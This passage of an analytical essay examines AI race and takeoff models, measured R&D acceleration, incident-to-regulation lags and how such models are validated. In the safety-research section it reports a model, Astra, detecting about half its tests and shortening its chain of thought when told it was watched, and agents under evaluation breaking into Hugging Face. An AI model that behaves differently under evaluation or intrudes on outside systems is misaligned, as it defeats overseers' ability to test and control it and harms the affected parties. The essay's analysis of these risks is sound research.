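More recent work finds that restrictions can backfire for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect the result to be worse than no AGI at all. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a company may as well try to win because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part.

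The same threshold determines whether limiting companies' resources is wise. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, more resources can also lower the risk because each company can devote more to safety. In that case, a limit on compute could make AI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to caution, or a careful public project can sometimes help.

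In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that a common speed rule chosen to maximise the joint payoff of three racing labs would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69. The 18 months is an input, because Gan sets the strength of competition to match it. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

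Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in his model it leaves the incentive to race unchanged. Even if every lab had to give 25 percent of its compute to safety, racing would still carry a 54 percent risk.

The 69-month rule would be very hard to maintain against a foreign rival. In Gan's paper on agreements, the rule gives only 0.06 percent of compute to capability research. Without a rival abroad, the risk would be 6 percent, but a racing follower would overtake the leader after 13.6 months. If the leader has to stay ahead and keeps its usual safety share, the best constant research share is 2.5 percent, and the global risk is 57 percent.

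## Which feedback relations are known, and which are disputed?

The results so far depend on causal relations that the modellers supplied. Five matter most: AI speeds up AI research, compute speeds it up too, followers learn from the leader, more capable AI helps safety research, and incidents lead to regulation. For most of these, researchers agree on the direction of the effect but dispute its size. For safety research, they also dispute whether more capable AI helps or hinders it.

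### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether AI tools speed developers up or slow them down became clear only recently. An influential 2025 trial found that the tools slowed experienced developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which more recent models speed developers up, though METR no longer considers its trial method reliable.

The best measurement of the size of this feedback comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They studied internal data on unreleased models, compute and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the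 true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

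METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and without AI the pace would be 1.2. On this reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 if the overall acceleration is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Changes in training methods can speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that on three of four measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improve two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure shows no acceleration.

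Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), by the commentator Brinsa, adds that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

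Anthropic's employees gave much larger estimates in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

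Some outside forecasts were much too low. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR's estimate of the acceleration may be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

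Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It would help to publish that evidence, and to run an experiment in which comparable teams work on the same research problems with successive generations of AI.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can double its pace while its staff and computing power are also growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition for it:

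r × ε × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. ε is the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. 6.5 is the number of points the index rises when training compute or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1. The loop then sustains itself if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or 15 percent. To estimate the gain per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over a similar period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent a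 point. This is below the 15 percent the loop needs, even using the fourfold figure, which they think is very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is increasing.

A different estimate of algorithmic progress could change this conclusion. The paper lists estimates from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, which could make r smaller than 1. The published data are too weak to show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

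Even a self-sustaining acceleration may be short. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and improving it further can't raise that factor above 2. Progress then stalls until AI also learns to improve the other part. Acceleration could also be confined to narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, and not reach the broad capabilities that most affect the economy. Gan's takeoff model uses a single capability index, so it can't distinguish narrow skills from broad capabilities.

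Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast algorithms improve inside companies, how the companies divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They suggest companies could publish all of this, but Anthropic may be reluctant, since it removed much of its data from METR's report to avoid helping competitors.

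### Compute, people and ideas

More compute speeds up research because developers can test more ideas. Modelers disagree about how far good researchers, human or AI, can make up for a lack of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treated compute as the only bottleneck, while in Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute.

Past data can't easily distinguish these views because labour and compute grew together. Staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe one study that tried to measure how well labour and compute replace each other, using changes in their relative prices, but its results were inconclusive.

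They also suggest estimating each input's effect from its share of spending. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in an input should raise research effort by a fraction of a percent equal to that share. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a frontier model. If compute made up all the rest, its share would be two thirds, compared with one half in Gan's equation. Halving compute would then slow research to 63 percent of its former speed, instead of 71 percent.

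That calculation is reliable only for small changes. A severe limit on compute might slow research much more, because new ideas are of little use if nobody can test them. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

Better algorithms may also need more compute before they show their full value. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year in large models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme model:

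C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If A already equals T, making algorithms ten times better adds nothing until compute grows. In the more usual model, C = A × T, the same improvement raises capability tenfold. A compute limit would therefore delay dangerous capabilities much more in the first model than in the second.

Recent evidence is mixed. METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, takes up a sizable share of compute. A company can increase that share quickly only while the share is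 small.

The clearest test would randomly assign different amounts of compute and labour to research teams inside a company. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options. A company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### How much followers copy

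Followers learn from the leader, so the leader's progress has a positive effect on theirs. The usual evidence for the size of this effect is the number of months between one developer reaching a benchmark score and another matching it. Gan's scenario assumes that the follower is six months behind.

Estimates of how far one developer lags behind another can be misleading if they compare only public models. In July, Anthropic finished training a model that it had still not released when METR reported in early November. A competitor that matched Anthropic's best public model in November might have been further behind than it seemed, unless it also had unreleased models. Differences in how heavily developers tune their models to benchmarks could also distort the comparison.

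Even a perfectly measured lag doesn't show how much the follower copies and how much it discovers itself. For a simplified follower whose own research proceeds at a constant rate, the earlier catch-up formula can be rewritten as

catch-up time = (L/c) × ln(1/(1 − c)),

where L is the lag and c is the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. With a six-month lag and no copying, catch-up again takes six months. If half the follower's progress comes from copying, it takes 8.3 months, and if 95 percent does, it takes 19. The same observed lag therefore fits a threefold range of catch-up times.

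Specific cases are just as ambiguous. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global problems, gives the example of DeepSeek. In early 2025, this Chinese company released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the compute. DeepSeek might have developed better methods, learned them from others, or both. 80,000 Hours also warns that a rival with fully automated research might make several months' progress while another developer paused for one month. That would require the rival to do much of its own research.

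Anthropic seems to think copying matters. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying the details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive, so the company had another reason to withhold it.

If the leader pauses, a follower that mainly copies should slow down, so a pause could distinguish copying from independent research. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining is probably too short to do this, especially since its other research continued.

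### Does stronger AI make safety research easier?

A stronger model can write code, run experiments and check results for safety and capabilities researchers alike, but it may also be harder to test. The balance between these effects matters because Gan's ranking of rules depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

There is some evidence that extra time helps with security. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its postponement. But the company had also moved more staff to security, and the count doesn't show how much of the work AI did or how serious the issues were. It is also easier to check whether software has been fixed than whether a model has the right goals.

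Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify. If that holds for safety research, AI will speed up security fixes and routine tests more than work on whether a model would behave well when it isn't being monitored.

The evidence for a negative effect comes from attempts to assess newer models. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers testing OpenAI's model Astra found that about half the time, it could tell it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written record of its reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

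If AI help doubled the number of tests a team could run, but the model recognised half of them and behaved differently as a result, the team would have the same number of informative tests as before. A similar problem affects monitoring, where one AI model watches another for misbehaviour. METR found in experiments that detection accuracy depends on the relative strength of the two models, so a better monitor may bring little benefit if the model it watches improves as much.

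Lifland doubts that AI companies' plans to use AI for safety research will produce a solution within a year or two. This doubt is a judgment about how hard the problem is, not a measurement of how much AI helps.

Researchers could measure the net effect by planting known flaws in models and recording how long auditors take to find them. Repeating this with new generations of both the models and the auditors' AI tools would show whether safety work is catching up or falling behind. The results would apply only to flaws that people know how to plant.

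### From incidents to rules

Some dates from 2026 can partly fill a gap in the AI Safety Camp's model, which has no measured delays between incidents and rules.

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training. In September the government learned that a portal for Medicare, part of the US public health insurance programme, had been accessed in June. The governor of Illinois signed the AI law SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits don't begin until 2028.

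A lag can also start with a warning sign instead of an incident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR (2026) had earlier judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about these risks.

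The table converts the lags into capability growth using the length of task that AI can complete. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, that length has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024 and about every seven months over the longer period.

| Start | Response | Lag | Doublings at 3.5 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, mid-July | OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | 5 weeks | 0.3 | 0.2 |
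| Access to the Medicare portal, June | Government told, September | About 3 months | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's models of 15 July | METR says they may have crossed a warning threshold, 5 November | 3.7 months | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Illinois SB 315 signed, July | Audits begin, 2028 | At least 17 months | 4.9 | 2.4 |

In the 17 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audits, the tasks that AI can complete would become about 29 times as long if the faster trend continued, or about five times as long on the slower trend. The 17 months don't include the time needed to write and pass the law. If a government learned of an incident three months after it happened, and legislators passed a similar law that same day, audits would begin 20 months after the incident.

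These lags don't prove that the incidents caused the responses. 80,000 Hours attributes OpenAI's pause to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking, without mentioning Hugging Face. Anthropic said that no safety or security incident prompted its own postponement. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has acted on yet, which makes the typical lag look too short.

Public concern doesn't necessarily produce rules either. 80,000 Hours reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Competition can weaken existing safeguards. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar protections. Local opposition has had more direct effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite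 at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

A public register of incidents would let researchers estimate how often an incident leads to a rule and how long that takes. It would need to record when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, when the government heard of it and when any rule took effect. It would also have to include incidents that led to no rule.

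### The evidence compared

| Relation | Sign | Best current measurement | Who disputes it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Positive | About 2 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI (METR) | METR itself gives a range of 1.3 to 3; Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the loop is self-sustaining yet | The redacted data; trials with successive models; research spending by input |
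| Compute speeds up research | Positive | No reliable estimate; spending shares suggest an elasticity near two thirds | Modellers differ on whether people and AI can replace compute | Randomised allocation of compute and labour |
| Followers copy the leader | Positive | A lag alone fits catch-up times from 6 to 19 months in the example above | 80,000 Hours stresses rivals' own automated research; Gan assumes mostly copying | Followers' progress during a long pause by the leader |
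| Stronger AI helps safety research | Disputed | No net measurement; Astra recognised about half of its tests | Lifland doubts that AI help will solve alignment within a year or two | Repeated audits of models with planted flaws |
| Incidents lead to regulation | Probably positive, but weak | Lags from five weeks for a company's response to at least 17 months for a law's audits | Companies and commentators give other reasons for the pauses | A register that includes incidents without a response |

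## How can such models be tested, and where have they failed?

A modeller can often tell that a relation in a model is wrong even when nobody has measured the right one. *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) sets out the usual order of tests. The modeller first examines the structure, then runs the model under unusual conditions, and only then compares its output with historical data. Barlas calls a model valid if people have good reason to find it useful for its purpose, so a model may be valid for teaching how feedback works but not for setting the date of a pause.

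### Testing structure before fit

Tests of a model's structure don't require running it. The modeller compares each equation with what people know about the real system, and checks that each constant corresponds to something real and that the units on both sides agree. The modeller also tries extreme values, because people often know what must happen at an extreme even if they can't say what happens in between. The capacity-limiter equations used earlier fail the extreme-value test because they let regulation speed up without limit. The result for Gan's learning equation is less clear. It implies that in a lab that gives safety research no compute, safety knowledge still grows at half its usual rate for as long as the lab exists, which is plausible for a few months but much less so for a decade.

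In the second stage, the modeller runs the whole model with extreme or altered settings and asks whether the real system would respond the same way. Barlas considers these tests the most promising in his later article, *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), because they produce numbers and reveal mistakes in the model's structure.

The third stage compares simulated behaviour with past behaviour. Barlas looks for patterns, such as trends and the timing of peaks, rather than exact values. He warns against relying on tests of statistical significance, because failing to find a significant difference between a model and reality is only weak evidence for the model. He knows of no general statistical test for a single boom or collapse, so the analyst has to compare features such as the height of the peak. An AI takeoff would be a single event of this kind,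 with no earlier one for comparison.

### Right behaviour for the wrong reasons

Barlas's experiments in *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* show why checking the fit to past data comes last. He simulated an epidemic and treated it as the real world. People in it fall ill, recover, become immune for a while and then lose their immunity. The number of visibly ill people rises and falls about every 32 months while the population grows. Barlas then built three deliberately flawed models of this world, and all three closely reproduced its record.

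One model assumed that immunity lasts for life. This removed the loop that causes the cycles in the simulated world, so Barlas raised population growth until births supplied enough new susceptible people to produce similar cycles. The model failed when he changed the conditions. Halving fertility in the simulated world only made the upward trend less steep, but in the model it lengthened the cycle from 35 months to 60. When nobody recovered, illness in the simulated world rose sharply and then declined as people died, while the model kept cycling.

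Another model replaced births and deaths with a steady inflow of about 23 people a month. It matched the record about as well as two runs of the simulated world with different random noise matched each other. But when nobody recovered, it predicted continued growth instead of decline. In the simulated world the visibly ill have no children, and a fixed inflow can't reflect that.

A model of AI could go wrong in the same way. If a modeller attributes all past progress to compute when help from AI caused part of it, the model might match the past and still greatly overstate what a compute limit would achieve. To detect the mistake, researchers need a real change in conditions. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is one, but in the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of this length delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by only about two weeks. Nobody could detect so short a delay when the forecast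 date is uncertain by many months.

### Why a good fit cannot prove a model

Rykiel (1996) noted that ecologists have disagreed about whether validation is essential or impossible. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes a well-known argument that it is impossible. Verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the symbols include everything that matters. A groundwater model describes an open system. Its builders measure the rock in a few places and have to make assumptions about the rest.

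If such a model makes a wrong prediction, its builders may be unable to tell which assumption was at fault. A correct prediction does not prove the model correct, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled out. For example, if a model predicts three doublings of AI capability this year and three occur, the model could still be wrong.

Modellers often test a model by fitting it to the first half of the data and checking it against the second. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails this test and the modeller then adjusts it again, which makes the second half of the data part of the calibration. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with later events. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen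 a later change in it, and several had relied on records too short to show the full range of natural conditions. Models of AI can have all of these problems.

Oreskes and colleagues still think models are useful for exploring what-if questions, identifying the most needed data and challenging existing beliefs. They advise scientists to be suspicious when asked to use a model to confirm a result chosen in advance. On this view, a takeoff model that matched several years of benchmark scores would deserve further study, but its estimate of a pause's effects could still be badly wrong.

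### Two curves that share a past

A small example shows how much structural uncertainty can matter. Curve A doubles every four months. Curve B also takes four months for its first doubling, but each doubling after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The time that B needs for n doublings is

T = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

| Month | Doublings so far, A | Doublings so far, B | Growth during a 12-month wait from this month, A | Growth during the same wait, B |
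|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 times | 10 times |
| 12 | 3 | 3.4 | 8 times | 40 times |
| 24 | 6 | 8.7 | 8 times | 9,100 times |
| 36 | 9 | 22 | 8 times | No finite value |

After a year, B is only 31 percent higher than A, and benchmarks rarely measure capability that finely. Somewhat finer measurements would not help much, because a third curve that doubles steadily every 3.55 months stays within 11 percent of B throughout the first year. But by month 36, the third curve has doubled about 10 times and B about 22 times.

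How much growth a delay allows depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. On curve A, a year of action delay allows an eightfold increase, whenever it begins. On curve B, it allows a 40-fold increase if it begins in month 12 and a 9,100-fold increase if it begins in month 24. A government could eventually tell from the data which curve was right, since by month 24 B is 6.5 times as high as A. But if it waited for that evidence and B turned out to be right, it would have very little time left.

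Varying the parameters would not reveal the problem. An analyst who assumed steady growth might try every doubling time from three to five months and get between 7 and 12 doublings after three years. That range is far below 22, even though it looks cautious. Gan's work on pause agreements involves a similar structural choice. The risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 7 or 79 percent, depending on when the danger is assumed to end.

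Curve B fails an extreme-condition test because it reaches infinity in month 40, so it must be wrong eventually. It could still be right for the next two years, which may be the only period that matters for a policy decision.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The most famous dispute about a system-dynamics model concerns *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that Donella Meadows and her colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome. Their model, World3, was based on an earlier one by Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. It linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. When the model assumed that past trends would continue, population and industry grew until they exceeded what the planet could support, and then collapsed.

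Nordhaus (1973), in *World dynamics*, attacked Forrester's model as measurement without data. He plotted birth rates against national income for several countries and showed that they did not follow one of Forrester's equations. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had tested a single equation and held constant every other influence, though these had varied in the real countries. When they ran the whole model, its birth rates roughly followed the data. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the model, recounts the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He says that Forrester used historical data to choose parameters but did not formally fit the model to the data, because he wanted to explore how the system behaves rather than make exact predictions.

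The reply is right that data in which everything varies at once can't test one equation alone. But a rough match between the whole model and past data is also weak evidence, since Barlas's flawed epidemic models produced a much closer match. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, an early review for the research organisation RAND, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how appropriate their model was.

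The modellers believed that collapse was a robust result because it appeared under all the assumptions they had tested. After they published a sequel, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, explained why this was less impressive than it sounded. They had doubled the stock of natural resources, doubled food production and removed the limits on pollution, but none of these runs included continuing technical progress. In a simple growth model of his own, income per person keeps rising if

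h > (1 − ω − δ)·n + λ·μ.

Here h is the yearly rate of technical progress, n is population growth, and μ is the share of the remaining natural resources used each year. The contributions of labour, capital and natural resources to output are ω, δ and λ. With ω = 0.6, δ = 0.2, λ = 0.1, n = 1 percent and μ = 0.5 percent, technical progress has to exceed 0.25 percent a year. In developed countries it had historically been 1 to 2 percent, so adding technical progress changes the model's result from inevitable decline to lasting growth.

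Nordhaus's formula also makes a structural assumption, that labour and capital can replace scarce resources without limit. If an essential resource runs out, output declines however well markets work. Nordhaus accepts this and concludes that only evidence about the real economy can settle the dispute. He also shows that the population in even a very simple model can grow steadily, move in regular cycles or fluctuate chaotically, depending on the model's parameters. He doubts that anyone fully understood how World3 behaved, including the people who built it.

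Later comparisons with data gave mixed results. In the basic scenario of the 1992 sequel, food production per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40 percent over three decades, but actual production per person has risen. Yet Graham Turner found in 2008 that data from 1970 to 2000 agreed well with the basic scenario of the original book. In 2021, Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four World3 scenarios. The two that fitted best were one that ended in collapse and one with much faster technical progress that ended in a moderate decline. Half a century of data was not enough to tell these two apart because, like curves A and B, they differ mainly in years still to come.

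### Climate-economy models

American Scientist (2012) raised the question of how the method behind *The Limits to Growth* differs from that of models policymakers take more seriously, such as climate models. One difference is that climate models rest on well-tested physics. To estimate what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society, however, economists have to add equations for economic damage, which are much less well established.

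Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in a 2013 article that we learn "very little" about climate policy from such combined models, and that they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. He wrote that the modellers' choice of discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today, is arbitrary and has a huge effect on the results. He also argued that the damage equations have no basis in theory or data, and that the models give no information about a possible catastrophe, which he considered most important.

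Martin Weitzman's work gives an example of the problem with damage equations. A standard equation, with T for the warming in degrees Celsius, is

share of output lost = 1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²).

In 2012 Weitzman added a term, (T/6.081)^6.754, to the denominator of the standard equation. At 2.5 degrees of warming, the standard equation gives a loss of 1.5 percent of output and Weitzman's gives 1.7 percent. At 6 degrees, the losses are 8 percent and 50 percent. No modern economy has experienced either level of warming, so economists have no direct data for choosing between the equations.

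Defenders such as John Weyant, who has organised many comparisons of these models, value them mainly for showing how parts of the climate problem interact. Governments that regulate emissions also need some figure for the damage, and leaving it out means treating it as zero. This is a reasonable defence of having a model, but it doesn't make the figure more accurate. Gan's hazard equation has the same limitation, since it also has to assign a danger to levels of AI capability that nobody has observed.

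### What would an earlier lockdown have saved?

Estimates of how many deaths an earlier Covid-19 lockdown would have prevented are the closest thing to a real test of a delay model. The danger grew exponentially, governments acted on known dates, and researchers recorded what followed.

Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020) fitted a model of COVID-19 transmission in US counties to reported cases, deaths and people's movements. They then reran it with the same reductions in transmission starting earlier. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that starting one week earlier would have avoided 55 percent of the deaths reported by 3 May 2020. This assumes that Americans would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths. A model of an earlier AI pause must similarly assume that governments and companies would have complied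 equally well before the incident that alarmed them.

The UK inquiry's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths in England matches a 2021 study from Imperial College London by Edward Knock and colleagues. In their model, there were 48,600 first-wave deaths, or 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier. The second number has a 95 percent interval of 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have avoided between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. The single figure of 23,000 omits this range, which is itself valid only if the model's structure is right.

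In 2021, Simon Wood and Ernst Wit disputed the structure of the Imperial model, which allowed the trend in transmission to change only at selected dates, such as those of government announcements. They rebuilt the model so that the data could determine when transmission changed, and they corrected some of the assumed delays between infection, symptoms and hospital admission. In their version, infections were probably falling some days before the lockdown began, perhaps because people had responded to earlier advice. They concluded that the Imperial model gave no sound basis for estimating how many people would have died if the lockdown had begun on a different date.

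Their criticism is more about which measure stopped the growth than whether timing mattered. Infections in England were doubling every three to four days in the first half of March. At 3.5 days, a week of unchecked growth multiplies infections by four, so stopping that growth a week earlier would have saved many lives, whether through a legal lockdown or voluntary caution. The claim that moving only the date of the legal lockdown would have saved 23,000 lives is much less certain.

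Even with daily data on deaths and hospital admissions, epidemiologists disagreed about how much harm a one-week delay in acting had caused. Estimates for AI should have much wider ranges.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could replace the best human programmers. It gave considerable weight to an accelerating curve like curve B, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

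The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this forecast in June 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, so the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. On curve B, for example, a milestone 15 doublings away arrives in about 32 months. If today's AI were a thousand times less capable, the milestone would be 25 doublings away but would still arrive in about 37 months. On curve A, the same change adds 40 months. titotal also argued that several curves fit the short record but predict very different futures. He accepted the use of rough models but objected to people treating them as rigorous research.

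Lifland replied for the team, acknowledged some of the errors and revised the model. He defended acceleration with a conceptual argument. He argued that an AI able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so if such an AI is possible, growth in the time horizon must speed up at some point. This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time. The team has since replaced the forecast with the takeoff model described earlier.

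In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after about 37 months. But METR's November findings on Anthropic suggest that progress then sped up considerably, and the project moved its forecasts earlier again.

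The grading was a real test because the team had published dated predictions that could turn out wrong. But the team graded its own work, and 2025 came before the events that matter most. A slow first year is evidence against the scenario's early dates, but only weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research. The grade therefore can't show whether the takeoff model correctly estimates the effect of a waiting period.

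### Calibration to judgments

Calibrating a model to an expert's judgment shows what that judgment implies, but the result can't count as evidence that the judgment is right. Gan notes that his risk ceiling, about 1.6 percent a month for each company, is close to the AI Futures Project's own example of 1 percent. The similarity doesn't confirm either number, because he derived the ceiling from the project's other judgments.

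A single guess can determine a model's conclusion. Gan fitted safety productivity so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, taking the 40 percent from the project's worked example. If he had used 60 percent instead, the same method would have given a productivity of about 42 percent of his value. He says any rule needs at least 57 percent of that value to keep both the ceiling and the deadline, so a policy that is difficult in his model would have become impossible.

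Modellers can at least test whether the judgments are consistent. With the fitted productivity and the kind of pause Gan used to fit it, his equations imply a risk of about 57 percent after a six-month pause and 18 percent after a 24-month pause. He could ask the people who supplied the 40 percent to estimate the risk in both cases before showing them his figures. If their estimates were very different from his, the equations would not represent what they believe. Agreement would show that their beliefs are consistent, though the beliefs could still be false.

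Precise results can make a model look better supported than it is. In Gan's pause-agreement paper, cooperation is possible until month 18.9, but if the leader needs one extra month to restart its programme, that date moves by about four months. The decimal place helps readers check the arithmetic, but a negotiator would find it more useful to have a range and a list of the assumptions that most affect the date.

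### When publication changes the outcome

A published model can change the events it describes. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if neither the government nor the public responded. The government imposed restrictions, people changed their behaviour, and far fewer died. The lower death toll doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because its condition was never met. Similarly, if *AI 2027* had persuaded companies to slow down, late milestones would not count against its forecast of full-speed development.

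Publishing a forecast can also make a bad outcome more likely. If two governments believed Gan's result that a pause stops being enforceable in month 18.9, each might prepare to leave before then and expect the other to do the same. The agreement could then fail well before that month. Similarly, a forecast that a rival is about to make a breakthrough could start the race it describes.

This makes it harder to check a model against events, but not impossible. The modeller can store a dated copy of the model and the policies it assumes. Someone else can later replace those policies with the ones governments and companies actually adopted, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the result with what happened. Epidemiologists can do this with records of how much people reduced their contacts. For AI, an independent group would need to know when each company's waiting periods began, which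 research they covered and how much compute went to that research.

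## Can a model guide decisions when its structure is disputed?

A government may have to choose a policy before researchers agree on which model is right. One approach is to run many versions of a model, look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them, and find the conditions under which it fails.

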